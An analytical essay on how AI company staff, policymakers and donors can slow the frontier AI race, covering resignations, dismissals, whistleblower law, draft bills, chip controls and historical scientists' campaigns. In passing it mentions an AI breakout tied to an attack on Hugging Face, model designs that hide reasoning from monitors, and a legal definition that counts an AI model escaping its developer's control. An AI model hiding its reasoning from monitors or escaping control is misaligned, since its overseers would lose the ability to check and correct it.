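| By late August | OpenAI lets METR's investigators work in its offices for six days | No; they were studying the breach |
| 8–11 September | Staff at both companies speak publicly about extinction | Yes; several were replying to him or echoing him |
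| 12 September | Amodei calls for a slower pace and promises embedded evaluators | Perhaps the timing |
| Autumn | California sues OpenAI | Hardly; the suit concerns the breach and other incidents |

Earlier in 2026, a safety researcher at Anthropic, where Coxon also worked, resigned to pursue poetry and warned that the world was in peril. His warning was similar to Coxon's, but he left before the breach, and his departure had far smaller consequences. This suggests that Coxon would not have been heard without the breach. However, Coxon's claims were also more explicit and senior colleagues backed him, which may explain some of the difference.

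Zvi calls Coxon the tipping point of a "preference cascade", in which people who privately hold a view start to express it once they see others doing so. That seems a fair description of the days after Coxon resigned. It fits Amodei's essay less well, since Amodei had already signed the July letter and would probably have written something similar before long. If Coxon brought the essay and the promise of evaluators forward by a month, he should get credit for that month. Most of the credit for the change in the companies' positions should go to the breach, but Coxon deserves much of the credit for the change in what their staff were willing to say.

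### A resignation and three dismissals at OpenAI

In early October, David Robinson resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years and explained why in The Atlantic. He had led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier launches. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, he mainly criticised "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing a model and strengthening its safeguards when problems appear.

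Robinson wanted developers to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning. He wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never had an OpenAI colleague with experience making aircraft or reactors safe. This complaint is more useful than a general warning because a company can act on it by hiring such people, and outsiders can check whether it has. Joshua Achiam, who used to lead OpenAI's mission alignment team, called the core of the criticism "substantial and correct". OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

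Robinson's departure coincided with that of three other researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, whom OpenAI fired on 1 October. Wang and Balesni worked on alignment, and Korbak was on the safety team. All three had posted about the dangers of AI in September. Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but "very happy" that he was allowed to say so, as The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* reports.

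The dispute seems to have begun with a leak. A September article described a design in OpenAI's new model, Astra, that makes its reasoning less visible to people. OpenAI's security staff suspected that the three safety researchers had passed details of model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. They called the three into meetings and asked to see their personal phones and Signal chats, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, which relays the Wall Street Journal's account.

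OpenAI says its investigation found that the three researchers broke clear rules on sensitive information. Its research leaders later said there had been "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the three had described, and that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Their statement, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, doesn't specify what the breach was.

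The researchers deny breaking the rules. Korbak said managers objected to how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job as OpenAI's technical contact for its investigation. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI reasoning visible to monitors, and said he had removed sensitive details from what he shared. In Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, he says he believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

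Outsiders can't tell who is right while OpenAI keeps its evidence private. A company has a legitimate reason to stop staff from leaking designs that rivals could copy. But Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, suspects that the stated reasons were pretexts because, he says, OpenAI gave each of the three a different reason and then fired them all at the same hour. OpenAI had also fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 over alleged leaks, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*.

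The three used their dismissal to press OpenAI's board and safety committees, in a letter, to give outside monitors access and commit to keeping models' reasoning visible. OpenAI publicly agreed that keeping reasoning visible needed a commitment from the whole industry, including itself, and said it was finalising the contracts with outside assessors that it had announced in November. But it had already promised assessors access before the dismissals, so the letter may only have made that promise harder to drop. The three also feared that colleagues would now be less willing to disagree openly.

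### Why a few people can matter more than their labour

Lost labour explains little of this, since even the loss of a tenth of the staff slows progress by only about 4 per cent in the earlier model. Coxon himself acknowledged that his departure would not slow the race on its own, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. But Anthropic's latest delay lasts at least six weeks, or about 1,000 hours. If Coxon raised the chance of that delay by only one percentage point, he slowed the company by ten hours in expectation, compared with less than two hours a year for an average researcher's labour. (The percentage is invented, and nobody has shown that he influenced the delay at all.)

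Employees can have such an effect by sharing information that the public, governments and investors don't have, and they can make their warnings more believable by giving up money to speak. The evidence so far suggests that documents and specific facts change companies more reliably than general warnings do. Kokotajlo's dispute over exit agreements ended a specific practice within days, while OpenAI responded to the "Right to Warn" signatories, who gave fewer details, by pointing out that it had a hotline.

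Protest can also make it harder for a company to recruit and keep staff. Wiblin argues that public criticism works partly because companies fear that their own employees will come to see them as "the bad guys". If a developer has 2,000 technical staff who each cost $5 million a year, and bad publicity forces it to pay them 2 per cent more, its costs rise by $200 million a year. A company facing that expense has good reason to drop an unpopular policy, even if its executives still believe in it.

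Researchers with the rarest skills can bargain directly with their employers. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Staff also say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards supporting a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company ultimately bases its policies on what it sees in its own technology. Growing public hostility to AI probably contributed too, since executives who expect regulation have a reason to help shape it.

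Staff can put only a limited amount of money at risk by threatening to leave, which helps to explain why they win some demands and not others. In the earlier example, a developer should be willing to pay up to $17 million a year for an average researcher, so twenty such people threatening to leave put at most $340 million a year at risk. That gives the developer ample reason to cancel a $25 million donation or give a few evaluators desks and laptops, but little reason to hold back a model for three months when, as at Anthropic, a quarter's revenue is $17 billion. To win a slowdown, employees would need to act in much larger numbers, include people who are exceptionally hard to replace, or reduce the cost to their employer by getting rivals to slow down too.

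Staff influence can also backfire. One source close to the Trump administration told Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI in Washington, where policymakers see AI companies as inconsistent. Governments may hesitate to negotiate a pacing agreement with executives whose own scientists could reject it. A company that fears leaks may also tell fewer employees what its models can do, so fewer would be able to warn others about the dangers.

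### A staff organisation across companies

In November 2026 the newsletter Astral Codex Ten proposed that safety-minded employees organise within each company and then cooperate across companies. A group called the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff already supports interested employees. Employees wouldn't need to form an official union, which in the US usually requires a majority in a secret ballot. Such a union can oblige the company to bargain, but it has less legal freedom to campaign on matters unrelated to work.

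The legal basis for organising would be the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, which protects "concerted activity". This generally means two or more employees acting together to improve their pay or working conditions. A company may not fire people for joining such a group or for planning demands with colleagues. Astral Codex Ten suggests starting with issues that affect both safety and work, such as safety team staffing, whistleblower protection and recursive self-improvement, which could put the researchers out of work.

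The boldest part of the proposal is an agreement between staff at rival companies. Suppose OpenAI tells its researchers to build a looped transformer, a design that runs information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more of its reasoning where monitors can't read it. Altman might say that Anthropic will build one first if the researchers refuse. They could then ask Anthropic's employees to promise to strike if their company built one. With that promise, OpenAI's researchers could refuse without handing the lead to Anthropic. Meta or a Chinese developer could still go ahead, but the agreement might become an industry standard or a starting point for governments.

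A staff organisation could help rival companies trust each other's promises to slow down, by protesting if its own employer broke one. This may be more useful than the ability to strike, since the race models suggest that companies need to see one another's restraint before they will match it. However, employees would have to share information about unreleased AI models, and OpenAI says it fired three people for mishandling sensitive information.

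Antitrust law is a further obstacle. Competing companies risk prosecution if they agree to hold back products, and Astral Codex Ten expresses the hope that employees can make deals their executives can't. American law exempts much union activity from antitrust rules, but the Supreme Court held in 1945, in a case about electrical equipment in New York, that a union loses this protection when it joins with businesses to restrict a market. An agreement that executives quietly encouraged their staff to make could be challenged on that ground.

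Astral Codex Ten concedes that the looped-transformer example "may straddle the border of legality", but welcomes a test case. It expects publicity to help the cause, courts to move slowly and any penalties to be weak. The expectation of weak penalties is optimistic, because a company that loses an antitrust case can owe triple damages.

Employees would also risk their jobs. The protection against dismissal covers strikes over working conditions, though a company may still hire permanent replacements. It does not cover a strike over a purely political demand, such as an international treaty. The 1935 act also excludes supervisors, so many senior researchers who manage teams may have no protection under it. If the company breaks the law, the usual remedy is reinstatement and back pay, which can take years to obtain.

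Astral Codex Ten argues that scarcity protects researchers better than law does, because a company can't easily replace dozens of them and would look terrible if it tried. OpenAI's October dismissals are evidence against this, at least for small groups. Safety researchers may be especially exposed, since losing them delays the next model less than losing the people who train it. Researchers may not stay scarce, either. The proposal calls for employees to act soon because AI could start to make them obsolete as early as 2027.

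KQED's *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions* (2026) reports that Silicon Valley's white-collar workers have mostly stayed outside organised labour. According to Tech Policy Press' *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push*, a recent union drive at Meta attracted hundreds of people within weeks. After employees objected to a programme that collects data from them, Meta let them pause it for up to 30 minutes at a time. This concession is small, but the union drive is still new.

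### What whistleblower law covers

California has the most specific American protection for AI staff. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The act bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, through events such as an AI model escaping its developer's control.

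SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so a pretraining researcher like Coxon probably wouldn't qualify. The employee must report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. Reports to journalists, outside researchers or evaluators such as METR don't count. If OpenAI fired its three researchers for talking to outsiders, the law probably wouldn't help them unless they had also reported a qualifying danger to one of the permitted recipients and could show that this contributed to their dismissal.

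Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns, give each person who reports one monthly updates on the response, and inform their directors every quarter. An older state law gives other California employees some protection, but only if they report a suspected breach of a law or regulation, and much of what worries AI researchers is legal.

In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a broader bill in Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, with support from both parties. It would cover contractors as well as employees, and would protect reports to regulators, Congress or the employer about security weaknesses, violations of federal law and serious dangers to the public. Employees could not sign these rights away, and those punished for reporting could get their jobs back with double back pay. The bill does not appear to have become law.

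Anthropic's staff gained another protection when the company listed its shares in November. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 forbids public companies from punishing employees who report what they reasonably believe to be fraud against shareholders. An employee who discovered that Anthropic had misled investors about a safety measure or the delay to its next model could invoke the Act after reporting it. OpenAI's staff can't yet rely on the Act in the same way because OpenAI hasn't listed its shares.

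Legal protection doesn't stop a company from working out who spoke. Astral Codex Ten warns that employers check how often each employee opened a leaked document, because someone agonising over it tends to reread it. It also warns against complaining internally and then going to the press, since the company will suspect the person who complained. But an internal complaint is one of the few steps that SB 53 protects. Psst, a non-profit that gives legal advice to technology workers, helps people decide where to raise a concern before they tell anyone at work.

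## What can people in policy change, at home and between states?

A law can delay every developer at once, so none of them loses its place to a rival, as a company might if it slowed down alone. The few people who write and enforce rules can therefore have a disproportionate effect on the race. But most bills fail, and a law that passes may not apply to competitors abroad.

A rule's effect depends on what it requires. For his race model, Gan borrows a scenario in which outside assessors estimate the risk each company is running and the government caps it. A forecasting group judges that the cap would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 per cent. The White House Accord has neither a cap nor penalties.

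### What each job lets a person decide

A member of the US House of Representatives may employ up to 18 permanent staff, who have to cover every subject from farming to war. The aide who handles technology may be the only person in the office who has read an AI bill closely. She can't vote, but she proposes amendments, writes questions for hearings and chooses which experts get a meeting. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a new House caucus on AI safety with more than two dozen members. The caucus plans to find out quickly what caused an AI incident and advise Congress on the response, so its members will need aides who can do that work.

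Staff at government AI institutes choose which dangers to test for and interpret the results, but they can't block a release. People who write technical standards have influence that is harder to see. They help define what counts as "adequate" when a law requires "adequate" tests. America's standards agency, NIST, would do more of this under two of the bills listed in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

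Think-tank researchers have no formal power, but they can have a detailed plan ready when officials want one. Verification researchers work out how an inspector could tell whether a company or country is keeping to a limit. Diplomats choose topics and draft wording, though they need approval for anything binding.

Most government jobs are fixed posts, so if one person turns a job down, someone else will usually take it. This greatly reduces a person's impact in a popular job in Congress, but less so at an institute that struggles to hire engineers.

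Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of at least 60 days, or 1,440 hours. An aide who raises the chance of such a law by a tenth of a percentage point adds about 1.4 hours of expected waiting for each generation of models. That is close to the time an average researcher's labour saves her employer in a year, but the law would apply to every American developer and leave their order unchanged. A tenth of a point may be too high, however. If 1,000 people work on the law and together raise its chance by 10 points, the average person contributes a hundredth of a point, which adds about nine minutes of expected waiting.

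### Who wrote California's law, and who wrote the chip controls?

In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a frontier AI bill written by California state senator Scott Wiener. Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, and Wiener drew on their report for a milder bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after the veto. SB 53 required large developers to publish safety policies and report serious incidents within 15 days, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*. In a reply to critics that Mowshowitz reprints, Amodei says Anthropic played "a key role" and argued for a stronger version. This is his own account, and Anthropic publicly endorsed the bill only in the month the legislature passed it.

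Some state would probably have acted without Wiener. New York's legislature passed a frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, before California enacted SB 53. Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics* notes that Bores, an assemblyman, was the act's lead sponsor. But Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to SB 53 before she signed it that December. Wiener's most lasting influence may therefore be on the wording of AI laws. SB 53's threshold for a catastrophic risk, more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage, has since appeared in a draft federal bill.

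It can take fewer people to stop a law than to pass one. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's legislature, wrote a bill that would have made AI developers publish safety plans and report incidents, and it cleared a House committee without dissent. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House then wrote to the Utah Senate's Republican leader to oppose the bill, and it died. Fiefia has since beaten a sitting state senator in a primary and plans to try again with the legislation.

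The October 2022 controls on chip exports to China offer stronger evidence that a small group can change the race. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) traces them to analysts at two institutions. Jason Matheny led the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, where Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan helped write reports on restricting China's supply of chips and the machines that make them. Chris McGuire led research at a commission on AI and national security that Congress had set up. By 2021 all five had joined the Biden administration. Several former officials call Chhabra a key architect of the policy because he won the cooperation of four departments. The national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, backed the plan.

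The analysts built on an existing rule that covered goods made abroad with American technology. Trump's first administration had used it in 2020 to cut off the Chinese company Huawei, so some tightening was likely under any president. China's military exercises around Taiwan in August 2022 also made officials more willing to act. The analysts' main contributions were to extend the rule to AI chips for all of China and to have it ready before Chinese companies could stock up on Nvidia's new H100. The timing may have mattered as much as the idea, because leads in this race last months.

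Other people have since reversed part of this work. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy H200 chips. By then, many specialists had left the government. "Imagine trying to build a nonproliferation regime with no physicists," one former official told The Wire China. A policy that a few experts built inside government is vulnerable once they leave, unless Congress turns it into law.

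### The rules in December 2026

California's SB 53 is already in force, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both make developers disclose more about their risks, but neither limits how fast they may develop AI. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law. State courts may do more. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that eight states suing OpenAI have asked for an order against further testing of advanced models until the company has adequate safeguards.

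Congress has passed no comparable law, and much of the debate there is about *preemption*, a federal law's power to override state laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. A House draft in June 2026 proposed three years instead (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said at a debate on preemption (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). His opponent, the head of a technology trade group, argued that conflicting state rules burden small companies most.

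The leading House bill is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. It originally barred states from adding their own rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. Trahan published a revised outline on 19 November that would allow stricter state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Obernolte has not endorsed her changes.

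Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, Stan reported in mid-September (*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Two weeks later the talks had stalled, according to Everett and Gold (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). As of 4 December, there was no consensus on what a final law should contain or whether it should override state laws, the Associated Press reported (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026).

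The midterm elections made a federal law more likely but not certain. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most Senate bills need 60 votes, so at least four Republicans would have to agree. If Trump vetoed a bill, supporters would need two thirds of each chamber to override him, or about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. An adviser whom those Republicans trust may therefore have more influence than another aide to a Democrat who already supports regulation.

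### Anthropic's draft bill

A bill that Anthropic had privately shared with a few congressional offices leaked to Politico in October. It would require large developers to test their models, publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Outside evaluators who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. The dispute was mainly over who could then stop the developer.

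| | White House Accord | FRONTIER Act as introduced | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could halt a model under it | Only the developer | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order | A federal court in Washington, if the Commerce Secretary asks |
| Outside audits | Promised | Required | Required; developers may pay the auditors |
| Officials' power to write further safety rules | None | Strong | Almost none |
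| State rules on risk disclosure, audits and incidents | Unaffected | No new duties for developers | Overridden |

Wiblin objects that the draft makes it very hard to halt a dangerous model. The government would have to prove an imminent risk and show that no milder measure would work, and do so again every 45 days. He thinks it's unclear whether a credible 10 per cent chance of human extinction next year would qualify. The draft also lists the power to halt a dangerous model among those that states would apparently lose. The leaked text doesn't connect this clause to the part that overrides state law, so as written, states would keep the power, but Wiblin can't see why else the clause would be there.

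Nathan Calvin, the policy advocate who had also criticised Anthropic's safety policies, thinks the bill would leave people less protected than they are now. Bores pointed out that Anthropic's own June framework opposed overriding state law without a rigorous federal regime. Mowshowitz quotes both in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, along with Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who called the bill "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier labs had offered, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

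Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered that the draft turned the June framework into legal language and left out some things the company wants. He said the power to halt a model is open to abuse, so a court should decide, as it does when a workplace becomes dangerous. He noted that the threshold for catastrophic risk came from California, and that the draft lets a court stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model or using it internally. States would keep their laws on child safety and whistleblowers, and their courts could still hold companies liable. Cimino promised to rewrite the preemption language and to look at stricter incident reporting.

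Anthropic has good reason to fear official discretion. The Trump administration banned it from Pentagon contracts in February and made it suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. Even Wiblin accepts that hostile officials could use a shutdown power to extract political favours while ignoring dangerous research. But the draft is a poor remedy, because only one cabinet member could go to court, and a hostile one could refuse to act against a reckless company they liked. Wiblin suggests letting state attorneys general petition the court too. Safety would then no longer depend on one official, and a judge would still guard against abuse.

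The episode also shows what people outside government can do by reading a bill closely. Within days of the leak, a few lawyers and writers had identified the main problems and Anthropic had promised changes. Their scrutiny made it harder for a weak bill to pass unnoticed, though they had little power to pass a better one.

### Lobbying, job moves and weak laws

Companies can afford far more lobbying than their critics can. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Companies can also gain influence by cooperating with officials. After the 2022 controls, makers of chip machinery did this well enough to persuade many officials that narrow, targeted rules would do, and they kept much of their business in China. A trade group claims that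 overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but that estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about how quickly businesses will adopt AI. An office without technical staff can't easily challenge such claims, which is a strong argument for technical people to work in government.

Many of those people later join the companies. Albergotti (2025) reports in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* that Chhabra joined Anthropic, as did Elizabeth Kelly, the former head of the US AI Safety Institute, and that Buchanan became an adviser. They brought knowledge that a careful company needs, and Anthropic was lobbying to protect state laws at the time. But Trump officials cited the hires as a reason to distrust the company. An official who hopes for a job in the industry also has a motive to regulate it leniently, although there is no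 sign that these three did. Someone entering government can reduce this conflict of interest by deciding in advance to wait a few years after leaving before joining any company they regulated.

A law can also entrench a low standard. Legislators who copy California's threshold don't have to defend a new number, and companies already know how to comply with it. The attack on Hugging Face fell far below that threshold. Anthropic's draft would require developers to report such a breakout, but an incident of that size would not by itself justify a halt. Weak auditing rules can have a similar effect. Bullock warned that if the government doesn't license auditors, they will compete to offer developers the cheapest and least troublesome audit.

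States can also weaken their own AI laws, and a lawsuit can apparently lead them to do so without reaching a verdict. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced its 2024 AI act with a milder law in May, before any court had ruled on challenges from xAI and the Justice Department. The privacy group EPIC complained that the new version dropped important testing requirements.

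### Scientists and weapons

A country's laws don't bind its rivals, so people who want to slow an international race have to influence governments in other ways. Scientists tried this repeatedly during the twentieth century, with mixed results.

In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard drafted the letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that alerted President Roosevelt to the possibility of an atomic bomb. In July 1945 Szilard and 69 colleagues on the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless the United States had published its surrender terms and Japan had refused them. The petition had to pass through the army officers who ran the project, and Truman almost certainly did not see it before the attack on Hiroshima. After the war, Szilard and many other scientists successfully lobbied Congress to put atomic energy under civilian control,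 but the civilian commission went on to build thousands of warheads.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Germany would get the bomb first. When he learned in late 1944 that Germany had no serious programme, he left. Almost everyone else stayed, and the project tested a bomb seven months later. Rotblat had agreed to keep his reasons quiet, so his departure could not encourage others to follow in the way that Coxon's public resignation might. The project carried on after its original justification had disappeared, and other races could do the same.

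Rotblat achieved more through the Pugwash conferences, which he helped found in 1957. The first brought together 22 scientists from ten countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China. At these and other meetings, American scientists argued that missile defences would lead each side to build more missiles. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, dismissed that argument when American leaders made it in 1967, yet in 1972 the two countries signed a treaty limiting such defences. Soviet scientists who attended Pugwash also advised their government, so the meetings may well have helped. But both governments had other reasons to sign, because missile defences were expensive and unreliable, and the US Senate had come within a vote of refusing to fund one.

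The best case for individual influence is Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who learned about America's biological weapons as a government consultant in 1963. He argued that they were bad for American security because they could give poor countries a cheap way to kill as many people as a nuclear bomb would. He helped collect about 5,000 scientists' signatures against biological weapons. He knew Henry Kissinger from Harvard, and when Kissinger became President Nixon's national security adviser, Meselson sent him papers on the subject. Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969.

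Meselson was urging the government to give up something it could abandon with little loss. The army had never relied on biological weapons, the defence secretary wanted a review, and the death of thousands of sheep near a chemical weapons test site in 1968 had embarrassed the military. He probably made the renunciation earlier and broader than it would otherwise have been. It is harder to persuade governments to restrict frontier AI because they expect large military and economic gains from it.

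What happened next matters just as much for AI. In 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries agreed to ban biological weapons, but the treaty had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people.

Refusing to do the work has a weaker record. In the mid-1980s American physicists organised a pledge to turn down money from the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. About 6,500 academic scientists and engineers signed, including more than half of the faculty in the country's top 20 physics departments. The programme still found researchers and received billions of dollars a year. But the boycott showed Congress that many experts thought the shield would not work, and Congress gave Reagan less than he asked for. As with today's AI employees,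 the signatories' credibility probably mattered more than their refusal to do the research.

### Talking to China, and checking what it does

AI already has a version of Pugwash. In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists, including the computing pioneers Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio, met in Beijing and agreed on "red lines" for AI. One was that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval. Experts from the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing had been discussing military AI since 2019. In November 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The experts' talks may have made that easier, but the two leaders gave up little by agreeing, because neither wanted to hand the decision to a machine. Neither government has adopted the Beijing red lines.

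The official dialogue that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 gives experts a more direct route. The agreed channel for reporting serious incidents will work only if officials settle what counts as serious, how soon to report an incident and who receives the reports. A few specialists on each side may work out those details. Their work could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but it won't slow the race by itself.

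Any limit on speed would need a way to catch cheats, and technical work could help diplomacy most by providing one. Large training runs need many chips and a lot of electricity, which makes them easier to find than a laboratory growing bacteria. Suppose a country declares 50 large data centres and uses five of them for a forbidden training run. Inspectors who visit five centres at random have a 42 per cent chance of visiting at least one involved in the run. If the run lasts a year and they visit a new random five every quarter, the chance rises to 89 per cent.

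The example works only if the list is complete and inspectors can recognise a forbidden run without seeing trade secrets. Both conditions are hard to meet, because a state could hide a data centre or rent chips abroad, and a developer could describe research as ordinary customer service. Researchers are working on ways to track chips and to check what a data centre is computing without copying the model. Some of these methods already have commercial uses. According to Lau and colleagues, Nvidia now requires some overseas cloud companies to verify where its chips are.

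### Would restraint at home hand China the lead?

Opponents of regulation argue that American rules would slow American companies and let China win. This is a serious objection to a long pause by one country. If China caught up, the pause might leave the world with the same dangerous technology, controlled by a less accountable government.

The objection is much weaker against modest rules. If the American lead were nine months and a waiting period delayed American developers by two months with each generation of models, while Chinese developers lost no time, the lead would last four generations. In practice the waiting period might slow Chinese developers too, because many of them learn from American models. Some safety rules, such as security requirements, protect the lead, and others, such as incident reporting, take almost no time.

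Tighter controls on chip exports could also lengthen the American lead, but the US government has been less cautious about chip sales than its warnings about China would suggest. By May it had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 AI chips to Chinese buyers, according to Lau and colleagues. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping the H200 to China. In late November the leaders of both parties in the House supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, so a few congressional aides may be settling this question now.

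Controls also have drawbacks. China answered the 2022 measures by restricting exports of minerals that American industry needs, and each round makes the other side's promises harder to believe. In the race models' terms, the controls may increase enmity. They also give China a reason to build its own chips, after which the United States would have less to offer in a negotiation.

The history of biological weapons supports both sides of this argument. Nixon gave up the weapons before he had a treaty, and one followed within three years. The Soviet Union then cheated, but the United States lost little because it had other ways to deter an attack. Governments can risk moving first when a rival's cheating would do limited harm, as with a short delay or an offer to share incident reports. A deep cut in the pace of frontier research would need inspections first.

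## What can donors change?

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2026. A $1 million donation equals about 43 seconds of that spending. A gift that size can affect the race only if it changes someone's decision, for example by paying for the inspection methods that governments would need before they agreed to a limit on AI.

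### Who pays for AI safety

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates what the main funders of AI safety gave in 2025 and expect to give in 2026. The estimates add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, though some money is counted twice because funders give to one another. Six funders account for most of the 2026 total, which equals about 22 hours of the four companies' capital spending.

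| Funder | Expected in 2026 | Who is behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1 billion | Mainly Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna |
| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million | A non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | $200 million | Wealthy donors whom it advises |
| Macroscopic | $100 million | A Swiss non-profit that also invests in companies |
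| Astralis Foundation | $100 million | More than a dozen donors |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $64 million | Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, joined this year by Moskovitz |

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, supplies more than half. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the funder's head of AI grantmaking reports that it committed $352 million to technical safety, security and field-building in August, slightly more than in all of 2025.

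According to the same post, staff time limits Coefficient's work more than anything else. A Coefficient grantmaker estimates in *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that a new colleague would probably grant more than $30 million in her first year, most of which would otherwise go unspent that year. Her impact is less than $30 million, because Coefficient could still spend the money later. But if a grant loses a fifth of its value when it is delayed by a year, she achieves as much as a donor who gives $6 million. Such jobs are scarce, however, and Manifund found no open roles on Coefficient's careers page in mid-October.

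### Buying a voice inside a developer

In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy said it expected the main benefit to be a role in OpenAI's approach to safety and governance, rather than the research the grant would fund.

Karnofsky was a director when OpenAI published its charter in 2018, and when it set up a profit-making arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019. He left in 2021, the year his wife, Daniela Amodei, co-founded Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board later that year. She and other directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, and she lost her seat when he returned. Outsiders can't tell how OpenAI would have behaved without either of them. But the donor's bargaining power clearly shrank as the company grew. The grant was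 nearly a quarter of the roughly $130 million OpenAI raised in donations, but equal to only 3 per cent of Microsoft's first investment.

Critics say the grant sped up OpenAI, which went on to start the commercial boom, and made it more respectable among researchers who worried about AI. The second complaint seems stronger. OpenAI had several very rich backers, so most of its early research would probably have gone ahead without the grant, but few other funders could have reassured those researchers.

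Tallinn bought shares instead. He invested early in DeepMind and became a director, which gave him regular access to its founders until Google bought the company in 2014. In 2021 he led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million. Neither investment gave him control. DeepMind's other early backers included Peter Thiel's venture fund, so the company would probably have found the money elsewhere. Anthropic had fewer alternatives at first. If Anthropic would have needed three more months to raise the same sum elsewhere, its investors brought forward the arrival of a third strong competitor by up to three months. That is far more than the few hours that an engineer might speed it up, so an investor who worries about the race needs a much larger gain in safety to justify investing than an engineer needs to justify taking a job.

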